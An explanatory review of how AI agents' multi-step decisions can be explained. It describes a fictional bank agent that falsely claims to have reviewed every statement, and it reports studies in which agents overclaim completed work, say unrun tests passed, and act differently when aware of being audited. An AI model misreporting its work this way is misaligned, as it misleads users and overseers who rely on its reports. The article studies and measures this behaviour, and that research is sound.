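# Explaining the multi-step decisions of AI agents: summaries, intermediate steps and data lineage

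## What an AI agent decides and what an explanation of it must do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software lets the model call tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, and returns the results until the model finishes its task. An agent may read files, look up records, do calculations and change something in the world before it reports back. Banks, insurers, hospitals and governments are adopting agents. According to *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), these sectors also face the strongest transparency requirements.

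An explanation of an agent's decision describes how the decision came about. Raza and colleagues expect people who receive such a decision to ask why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. Older explanation methods deal mainly with the "why" of a single output. Most of an explanation of an agent's decision covers the "how", because the decision depends on everything the agent looked up, or failed to look up, before reaching it.

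### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent made by OpenAI, and other agents work in much the same way. A run, meaning one execution of an agent on one task, begins with a request from a user. The software joins the request to a set of standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model then does one of two things. It either writes a final message to the user, which ends the run, or it makes a tool call: a request to outside software, with arguments, for example to open a particular file. In that case the software carries out the call, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. One turn of this loop, in which the model chooses an action and receives its result, is a step. (Usage varies. Bolin's "turn" covers a whole run.)

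The context is all the text that the model receives at a step: instructions, earlier steps, retrieved documents and tool results. In Codex, each new context normally starts with an exact copy of the previous one, so the context grows during a run. But a run can include hundreds of tool calls, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in. When the context passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. Anyone who wants to know what the model received at a later step therefore cannot assume that it had all the earlier text.

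A run can leave behind a log and written reasoning. The surrounding software, not the model, writes the log, which records tool calls and their results. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that the model produces while working towards an action. The trace is the time-ordered record of the run. It consists of the log and whatever written reasoning the software kept, which may be little. In Bolin's example, the user's machine receives the model's reasoning as an encrypted block with a short readable summary, so a trace stored there would hold the summary but not the reasoning itself.

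A complete trace records the agent's run but not the state of the world afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

### A refused credit limit

In a fictional example, a customer asks a bank for a higher card limit, and the bank's agent handles the request in eight steps.

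| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request | The customer wants a higher card limit |
| 2 | Fetches the bank's policy | Debt payments may not exceed 40% of income |
| 3 | Lists the customer's monthly statements | 12 statements |
| 4 | Opens the latest three | The contents of three statements |
| 5 | Calls a credit bureau | A record seven months old, including a loan that costs $310 a month |
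| 6 | Estimates income | $3,100 a month |
| 7 | Computes debt payments | $1,395 a month, or 45% of income |
| 8 | Declines the request | A message telling the customer that the agent reviewed all 12 statements |

The customer paid off the $310-a-month loan five months ago, two months after the date of the bureau's record. One of the nine unopened statements shows the repayment. Without the loan, monthly payments are $1,395 − $310 = $1,085, which is 35% of the $3,100 income, so the request passes. The policy allows payments of up to $1,240 at this income. The agent's figure is $155 over that limit, and the correct figure is $155 under it.

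The agent did the arithmetic and interpreted the policy correctly. But it relied on an old record and didn't open a file it had listed, which contained evidence against that record. Its closing message also contained a false statement about its own work.

### One prediction and a sequence of decisions

Most methods for explaining AI systems were developed for single predictions, where the system is a fixed function, y = f(x), that turns an input x into an output y. In a conventional credit-scoring model, for example, x might contain income, debts and payment history, and y is a score. The usual explanation is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its estimated importance to the output. It might indicate that high debt payments lowered the score the most. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways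 to get these numbers. One can delete or mask part of the input and measure how much the output changes, follow the model's gradients back to the input, fit a simple model that approximates the complicated one near the case being explained, or average what a part contributes when it joins different combinations of the other parts.

A run has a different shape. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as a trajectory:

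τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes and oₜ is the observation that comes back. Raza and colleagues add the rule that connects one step to the next:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ← Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The agent samples each action from probabilities (π) that depend on its current state, and the observation that follows changes that state. For an agent built on a language model, the state is largely the context.

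In the table's numbering, a₄ opens three statements and o₄ is their contents, so the only statements in state s₅ are those three. By step 8 the state contains payments of $1,395 and a limit of 40%, and refusal is the sensible action given that state. Feature attribution at step 8 would probably assign a high score to the $1,395, and perhaps to the loan's line in the bureau record, which is still in the context. It could not score the statement that shows the repayment, because the agent never opened it. It also could not explain the agent's choice, four steps earlier, to stop at three statements.

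Chaduvula and colleagues think an explanation of an agent should show why it took a particular action at that point, given the alternatives it had. They tested attribution against traces and still see a use for it at individual steps, provided that it comes with the actions open to the agent and the parts of the state that shaped the choice, and that the local explanations can be combined into an account of the whole run. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, find the same gap in planners, robots and systems that learn by trial and error. Attribution can show which features influenced an action without explaining how the action serves the longer goal or how the agent expects to handle what follows.

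*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists among the risks of such systems that a mistake early in the chain can spread through the steps that depend on it. In the bank's case, steps 6 to 8 look reasonable given the earlier results, so a reader who inspects only the end of the run finds nothing wrong. The log alone is not enough to find the error either, because it accurately shows that the bureau returned a record with a $310 loan in it, but that record was out of date. Baier and colleagues allow for this by including the environment among the things to explain, alongside the decision sequence and the algorithm. They count any mismatch between the agent's picture of the world and the world itself as part of the environment.

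People wanted to question programs about their steps before language models existed. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised on infections, had the commands WHY and HOW for this purpose. According to *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, it answered them from a stored tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried. MYCIN could explain a conclusion by printing the rules behind it in English, but a language model has no such list of rules to print.

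### Three forms of explanation

Explanations of today's agents take three main forms. A summary is a short account in ordinary language. It is called a self-report if the agent writes it about its own run, and a log-based summary if a separate program writes it from the log or trace. An explanation by intermediate steps gives the reader the trace itself, action by action. Data lineage records which inputs fed into a decision and how they were transformed. It is part of provenance, the wider record of where data came from, who made it and who handled it.

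In the bank's case, the closing message to the customer is a self-report. The intermediate steps are the eight rows of the table, together with the full calls and results behind them. The lineage of the refusal goes from 45% back through $1,395 to the $310 loan and the bureau's record.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons for thinking it right. "Payments of 45% exceed the limit of 40%, so the policy requires a refusal" is a justification. "The agent counted a $310 loan from a seven-month-old bureau record, which brought payments to 45%" is an explanation, and the customer, who has repaid the loan, can see from it that the refusal was a mistake. If the customer had not repaid the loan, the refusal would have been correct, but an honest explanation would still have to include the fact that the agent opened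 only three of the 12 statements.

MYCIN's developers encountered this distinction early. The program could display the rule it was using, but *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account of the project, attributes many of the program's inadequate answers to a lack of "support knowledge", meaning the reasons why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* similarly argues that such rules can be supported only by appealing to deeper models of disease. The bank's trace has the same gap. It contains the 40% limit but no reason for choosing 40% over 45%, and more detail about the run would not provide one.

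*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) holds that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded of the decision, even when it is correct. That may be too simple for a customer refused by a bank, who also wants to know whether the bank is right. Some current work on agents nevertheless separates explaining a decision from judging whether it is correct. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns traces into readable explanations, and they state that it does not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

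### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers most often ask that an explanation be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The bank agent's claim to have reviewed all 12 statements is an example. It is false, but it sounds like careful work and gives the customer a reason to accept the refusal.

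For agents, it helps to distinguish faithfulness to events from faithfulness to causes. An explanation is faithful to events if it correctly reports which calls the agent made, in what order, and what they returned. It is faithful to causes if it identifies what made the difference to the decision. "The agent fetched the policy, opened three statements, called the bureau and declined" is entirely faithful to events but not to causes, because it leaves out the loan.

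Faithfulness to events is the easier of the two to test, because the explanation can be compared with the log. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. This objection is much weaker when a person is comparing a sentence with a list of recorded tool calls, and Vineis and colleagues use human annotators to do this.

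For causes there is no such record, and researchers have to intervene. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a definition that one can compute. Take a decision Y, insert a factor Δ into the input, and observe the new decision Y′ and the new explanation Z′. Then define

influence: I = 1 if Y′ ≠ Y, otherwise 0
mention: M = 1 if Z′ mentions Δ, otherwise 0

A faithful explanation mentions the factor if and only if the factor changes the decision, so that M = I. Over a set of cases, the correlation between I and M serves as a faithfulness score. The deletion test applies the same idea in reverse, by removing one input and running the decision again to see whether it changes. If Δ is the $310 loan, the agent refuses with it and approves without it, so I = 1 and a faithful explanation must mention the loan. A debt that costs $30 a month would give I = 0,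 because payments would still be 44% of income without it.

The definition is clear but strict, and it is hard to apply to agents. Suppose the repaid loan had appeared in two sources and the agent had counted it once. Removing either source alone would leave the ratio at 45%, so by the deletion test neither source would have mattered. The test fails here because it assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify. A model's outputs also vary from run to run, which is why Anthropic recommends several trials of each test task. For the same reason, one changed decision after one deletion is weak evidence that the deleted source mattered.

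The evidence is against relying on a model's written reasoning in place of such tests. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews findings that reasoning text can read like a valid derivation yet omit factors that affected the answer. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) extends the warning to agents, whose stated plans and reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications produced after the fact.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so critics can nearly always find an input for which it departs from the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

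### Coverage, checkability, intelligibility and timeliness

Coverage is the share of the relevant steps or inputs that an explanation mentions. The sentence "The bank declined because payments are 45% of income and the limit is 40%" draws on steps 2, 6, 7 and 8, which is half the run, but omits steps 4 and 5, where the problem began. A coverage figure therefore means little until someone decides which steps are relevant. Vineis and colleagues score coverage separately from faithfulness and call it exhaustiveness, but their definition of faithfulness also penalises omissions, so the two scores partly overlap.

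Checkability is the extent to which a reader can confirm an explanation against evidence that its author did not write. The claim about the 12 statements is false but easy to check, because the log records the agent opening only three files. "The agent considered the customer's full financial position" would be safer for the bank but worse for the customer, because nothing in a log could confirm or refute it. Vineis and colleagues build in checkability by letting their system record a task requirement as satisfied only if it can point to the supporting place in the trace. If the bank has kept enough of the run, it can attempt a stronger check called replay, which means running the agent again from a recorded point, with or without a change.

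An explanation is intelligible if its intended reader can understand and use it. The raw result of the bureau call may be what an engineer needs, while the customer would get more from a single sentence that names the loan. Sun treats usefulness to the reader as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show why good results for users are not evidence of faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

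An explanation is timely if it arrives while its reader can still act on it. Raza and colleagues distinguish transparency before deployment, during a run and after the outcome, and Baier and colleagues note that an agent can treat giving an explanation as another action to schedule. In the bank customer's case, a notice after step 5 that the bureau's record was seven months old would have let a member of staff open the older statements before the refusal went out, but the same notice a week after step 8 could only have supported an appeal.

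## Summaries that agents write about their own work

Many people who use an agent learn what it did from its self-report, usually its last message. Unusually, the system that needs explaining also writes the explanation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, contrast this with older automation, where a designer decided what a display or log would show the operator. The language model that chooses an agent's actions also writes its plan, running commentary and closing message. The model doesn't write the log, but the basic agent loop doesn't check the closing message against the log before the user reads the message.

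### Three faults in one message

Suppose the bank agent ends by writing, "We have declined your request because your debt payments are 45% of your income and our limit is 40%. We reviewed all 12 of your statements."

The last sentence is a false claim of work done, as a look at the log would show.

The message also does not mention that the 45% includes a loan from a seven-month-old bureau record, which is a serious omission. Checking each sentence against the log would not reveal this, because no sentence is about the record. A checker would have to start from the log and look for what the message leaves out.

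Suppose the second sentence read, "We retrieved the list of your 12 statements and checked your debts with a credit bureau." Every word is true, but most customers would take it to mean that the agent had read the statements and that the debts were current, so the sentence would hide the flaw that decided the case. This kind of fault is the hardest to catch, because the sentence matches the log and seems to cover what the customer needs to know.

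### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents make claims like the one about the 12 statements. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. In each, the agent receives a folder of files and a request for a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
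- a review of infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files)

The prompts ask the agent to report how it scoped its review. The tools work, the files exist, and each collection fits within the context limit of every proprietary model tested. The researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

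They ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line programs and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model ran each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios involving code. This left 1,140 runs in total.

A file counts as "touched" if a tool result contains at least one line found only in that file. An agent can touch a file by opening it, searching it or printing it with a bulk command, but not by seeing only its name. Reading by subagents, which are agents that the main agent delegates work to, also counts. In one run that passed as complete under this generous rule, the agent touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines.

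| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the untouched files. This rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full.

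The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in another 65.9% it did not mention the gap. A test that counted only false claims would have ranked Grok-4.6 as by far the most honest model.

Agents sometimes made true statements about their work without disclosing gaps in it. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not put its contents into the model's context. The review missed a defect in one of those 85 modules.

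Smyth and colleagues compare what the agent's final response asserts with what its own record contains, so these measurements require no judgement about intent. A contradiction counts whether the model was deceiving the user, guessing or careless, and regardless of the quality of the delivered work. The customer who reads that the bank agent reviewed 12 statements is misinformed in any of these cases. Intent would matter for choosing a remedy, but there is less evidence about it. The researchers suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, or that models learned to report completion on tasks so easy that they always completed them, but they tested neither idea.

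The measure requires some judgement about language. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each final response with the computed list of untouched files and classified the response as disclosing, omitting or denying the gap. The researchers repeated this eight times for each incomplete run, and all the verdicts agreed in 91.1% of those runs. This is evidence that the judge is consistent, but not that its verdicts are correct. Most disagreements were about whether a response had claimed a full review or only implied one.

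Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% versus 32.4%). Most of the difference probably comes from unread files, and the false claims themselves did not cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached their context, and 1.8% of the time when it had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects even more often, partly because many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But an admission gives the user a reason to look further. One Claude Opus 5 run reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap, information a colleague could have used to finish the review.

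Getting agents to read more led to fewer misleading reports, but a larger share of the remaining incomplete reviews were misleading. In 1,200 further runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, while the misleading share of those reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports therefore fell from about 276 to about 183.

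These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The test is also lenient in one respect, because it cannot detect false claims about files that the agent did open. When given a single flawed proof to check, some runs restated the flawed step in corrected form and certified that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one that had none.

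### Reports, plans and logs in real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied ordinary work instead of constructed tests. They analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in all. From each session they took up to three records: the plan the agent stated (P), the log of what it did (L) and its final self-report (R). They translated each record into a sequence of broad action types, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE, and computed four measures:

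omission = 1 − (log entries matched by a claim in R) / (all log entries)

recoverability = 2 × (actions correctly listed) / (actions listed + actions in L)

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |P| is the number of actions in P. For recoverability, a language model receives only the self-report and lists the actions the report implies. The formula then compares the number of actions of each type in that list and in the log. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what happened.

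For example, an agent plans to read a configuration file, update some code and run the tests (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). It reads two files and updates the code but never runs the tests (READ, READ, WRITE). In its report, it claims that it updated the code and ran the tests (WRITE, EXECUTE). Divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, omission is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, recoverability is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, and repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 1/2.

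In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, so self-reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.202. Both numbers largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Because each claim can match only one log entry, a four-claim report on 59 actions cannot have an omission below 0.93. A list of four correct actions would score 8/63, or 0.13, on recoverability. The observed medians were 0.949 for omission and 0.143 for recoverability.

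Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and the average divergence between plan and execution was 0.357. Divergence did not appear to do any harm, since it did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but it did predict repair. Reports tended to match the log when the agent had followed its plan, and drifted towards the plan as execution departed from it. An increase of 0.1 in divergence was associated with an increase of about 0.08 in repair.

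Part of that relationship follows from the formulas. At zero divergence the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Repair can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. This means the size of the correlation overstates how much the agents' reporting changed, but the finding is still useful because many reports did match an abandoned plan better than the actual work. The bank agent's false sentence would fit this pattern if the agent had planned to read all 12 statements and then stopped at three.

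The study did not reliably measure how many claims were unsupported. The researchers matched claims to log entries by fixed rules where they could and used a language model for the rest. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model and the human coder agreed on 56% of them, only slightly better than chance (Cohen's κ = 0.185). The model was much too lenient, accepting 67% of the claims when the human coder accepted 36%. The study's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often coding agents make false claims in real use. Neither is the human coder's figure, because the 99 claims came only from those that the rules could not match. The omission figure is more reliable, since a lenient model would tend to credit reports with mentioning actions they had left out, making the figure too low.

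In one hand-checked case, an agent falsely claimed that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files without running them. In another, an agent claimed that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command.

### Which omissions matter

A summary is meant to leave things out, so low coverage alone is not a fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. They also found that omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so reports left out about as much whether the work went well or badly.

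The bank's case shows that a summary's coverage is a poor measure of its usefulness to the customer. The message "The agent read the request, fetched the policy, listed the statements, opened some of them, called the credit bureau, estimated income, computed debt payments and declined" has an omission score of zero because it mentions all eight steps, yet it is useless to the customer. A message that mentions only two of the steps scores 0.75, but the customer can see from it what to dispute: "The calculation includes a $310 loan from a bureau record seven months old, and the agent opened only three of 12 statements."

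An omission matters if the missing fact would give the reader a reason to doubt the result or to check something before relying on it. Leaving out the age of the record or the nine unopened statements therefore matters, but leaving out the call that listed the statements does not. Most of the 91% of actions missing from coding reports are probably harmless omissions, since few developers need to know about every file search. However, a missing test run matters a great deal when the agent reports that the code is finished. The undisclosed gaps in OverclaimBench also matter, and brevity is a poor excuse for them, because the agents were asked in their prompts to report the scope of their reviews.

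An agent can disclose in a self-report only what it had some means of knowing. The bank agent could not have told the customer that the loan was repaid, because it never opened the statement that showed this. But its context did contain the date of the bureau's record and the number of statements it had opened. Readers can reasonably expect a self-report to include such facts, which take one sentence to state.

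### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some figures on false completion claims in system cards, which describe the tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a search of training episodes for final self-reports that contradicted what the model had done. An automated classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's, in training environments that both models had used. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it might well miss a statement like the one about compiling 221 modules, and the true rates are probably higher.

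Measured rates vary enormously with the choice of test. The same classifier flagged 0.20% of episodes across Claude Fable 5's full training. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs. These figures cover different tasks and apply different standards, so they do not contradict one another, but none of them is the overall rate at which Fable 5 misreports its work.

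Comparisons between Anthropic's own models do suggest improvement. Digital Applied gives 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the summary test where Fable 5 scored 4.6%. The training rates have also fallen across releases, although each model trained on a different mix of environments. In simulated audits, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. However, models may recognise audits, which makes the results less reliable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), citing a later card, reports signs in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. Nobody has established how much that changed the results, or in which direction.

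OpenAI's experience suggests that the problem is hard to remove through training. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6 models still lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work, and on OverclaimBench these models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Training an agent to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have completed.

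### Detecting false reports inside the model

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of a false completion report in the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing its context. They count a run as unfaithful if the final report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the record doesn't support that conclusion. A run in which the agent fails and reports the failure counts as faithful.

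Their detector is a probe, a simple statistical classifier that estimates the risk of an unfaithful report. It uses the model's internal states at the first and current steps, plus a weighted average of its states at the two or three steps before the current one. The researchers trained and tested it on 3,210 runs by three small open models, of which 940 were unfaithful. Some tasks were solvable, and others were designed to be impossible, for example because the tool for reading the required file returned only errors.

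The probe separated faithful from unfaithful runs better than language models that read the agent's answer and record. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (the area under the ROC curve), the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the three models, while the best language model judge scored 0.83 or 0.84. The estimated risk was often high before the agent wrote its report. When the risk passed a threshold, the software prompted the agent to review its evidence and disclose any failure or substitute source. In tests on two of the models, this cut the average share of unfaithful runs from about 57% to 16%. Simply instructing the agent to report limitations honestly cut one model's share from 80.9% to 33.1%, and adding the probe reduced it to 9.8%.

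The mix of runs in the data makes the probe look somewhat better than it is. Every unfaithful run came from an impossible task, while 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful runs came from solvable ones, so a probe that only detected trouble with the task would do fairly well. A harder test is to distinguish the unfaithful runs from the 839 runs in which the agent failed and admitted it.

The bank agent's false claim is different because all 12 statements were available and the agent stopped at three. Xu and colleagues did not build their tasks around skipped work like this. A bank would also need access to the model's internal states, which vendors of proprietary models do not normally provide. Even a perfect detector of false completion reports would not have flagged the seven-month-old bureau record, since the agent did make the call to the bureau and could have reported it truthfully.

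## Summaries built from the log by a separate program

A bank can use a log-based summary, written by a separate program, instead of relying on the agent's closing message. The program usually contains a language model, so it can also make mistakes, but its designers can restrict it to what the log contains. Some products already work this way. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, for example, describes a tool that summarises, clusters and searches agent transcripts.

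The simplest method is to give a language model the trace and ask what the agent did. Vineis and colleagues used this as a baseline for a more elaborate method. In that method, a model proposes entries for a structured report, fixed rules check the entries, and a model writes prose only after the check.

### From trace to structured report

The method has six stages:

1. The program converts the raw trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations. It gives each observation one of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response.
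2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements small enough to check one at a time. Some concern content, such as a fact the answer must contain, and others concern form.
3. At each step, the model proposes whether the agent acts as if it has met each requirement, and whether the trace contains evidence that it has. Every positive entry must point to a place in the trace.
4. Fixed rules discard entries that point to nothing or to the wrong type of item. An optional further check tests whether the cited text really implies that the agent met the requirement.
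5. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and label each requirement.
6. A language model turns the report into a short explanation of each step and an overall summary. It receives the report instead of the trace, and may refer only to items in the report.

The program infers what the agent takes for granted from its next action. An agent that looks up a hotel's address and then orders a taxi there is treating the address as known. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own text, such as its reflections or the arguments it sends to a tool. External evidence comes from outside the agent, mainly from tool results. Behaviour, internal evidence and external evidence each have two possible values, which gives eight combinations:

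| Agent acts as if it has met the requirement | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

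In the first four rows the agent's behaviour fits the evidence, and in the last four it does not.

Suppose the bank's instructions require the agent to review all 12 statements and work out what the customer owes each month. The customer's request mentions neither requirement, so the bank would have to give both to the program, which would not check anything the bank left out.

In its closing message, the agent treats the statement review as complete, but the tool results contain only three of the 12 statements. The claim is therefore labeled "ungrounded", and the narrator can report that the agent claimed a full review after opening three statements. However, if the agent had written "all 12 statements reviewed" in its reasoning, the program could have accepted that as internal evidence and labeled the claim "self grounded", which counts as consistent.

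The agent takes the customer's monthly debts from a credit bureau record. The program labels this figure "externally grounded", so the report contains no warning about the loan that decided the case. If the agent then sends the $310 to a calculator, the program could count that tool input as internal evidence and upgrade the label to "fully grounded", although the agent has only copied the same outdated figure.

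### How the method performed

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents that used tools to answer questions from two public test sets, GAIA and HotpotQA. The traces came from three agent designs. One alternates between reasoning and tool calls, another plans, acts and reflects in a loop, and the third produced TRAIL, a published collection of traces.

The researchers compared the full method with two shortcuts. In one, a model filled in the whole structured report in a single attempt, which the same narrator then turned into prose. In the other, a model wrote the explanation directly from the trace. The full method produced an explanation every time, but direct writing failed on 99 of the 548 traces, even with 20 attempts at each. The researchers note that some traces were too long for the free service plan they used.

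For 32 of the traces, covering 12 questions, a human annotator built a reference report by hand. The researchers then scored the structured reports as follows:

score = requirements matched, added up over all steps / requirements in the reference report, added up over all steps

An entry counts as a miss if it contains any error, even if the only error is a pointer to the wrong evidence. Reports from the full method scored 0.816 on average, and reports that a model filled in directly scored 0.061. This large gap is good evidence that the checking stages help. But a low score doesn't show that a report is mostly false, because a report could describe the agent's actions correctly and still score zero by citing the wrong evidence each time. The researchers also designed the metric and the form of report that it rewards.

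The full method scored 0.904 and 0.842 on the researchers' own two agents but only 0.644 on TRAIL. The TRAIL traces consist mainly of reasoning and show no explicit calls to outside tools, which may explain the lower score.

People also rated the finished narratives. The next table covers the 86 narratives that both a person and a model judge rated, and gives the share that the person rated positively.

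| How the narrative was produced | Narratives | Faithful to the trace | Complete | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Model-filled report, same narrator | 31 | 87% | 48% | 55% |
| Directly from the trace | 23 | 48% | 70% | 22% |

The paper's appendix gives 31% instead of 22% for the overall quality of directly written narratives because it includes all 26 that people rated. Three of these are missing from the comparison with the judge, and the percentages imply that people rated all three as good.

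Directly written narratives seemed complete more often than they were faithful, so a reader without the trace could easily have trusted them too much. People judged 90% of the narratives based on model-filled reports to be faithful to those reports, but the narrator could not restore what the reports had left out.

These results come only from question answering, where the goal is usually clear and the agent rarely changes anything in the world. They also cover only twelve questions, though with several traces for each. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran two of the agents and generated all the reports and narratives. A stronger model might write much better explanations directly from a trace, which would reduce the method's advantage. The method also depends on logging, whichever model is used. If the bank's software had not kept the date of the bureau's record, no program could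 have included it in a summary.

### How reliable model judges are

Human rating is slow, so researchers often ask another language model to judge explanations. Vineis and colleagues used Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor as the judge. People rated 22% of the 23 directly written narratives good overall, while the judge rated 83% of them good. Across all three methods, the judge gave a negative rating to only 11 of the 33 narratives that people rated poor overall, and to only 9 of the 25 that people found incomplete.

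This weakens the results that depend only on the judge. On the larger set of traces, the judge rated the full method and direct writing equally complete in 395 of 417 comparisons. People saw a clear difference in the smaller sample, so the ties probably reflect the judge's leniency more than the quality of the narratives.

The judge did better when it could compare a narrative with the structured report from the full method. It then rejected 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful to the trace. But it also became too strict, rejecting about 20 narratives that people had accepted.

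Missing content is a problem for other judges too. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, removed steps from 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems and asked three models to score how complete the reasoning was. Even with 70% of the middle steps removed, the average scores were around 3 out of 4. Those judges were older models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but the newer judge used by Vineis and colleagues was similarly lenient.

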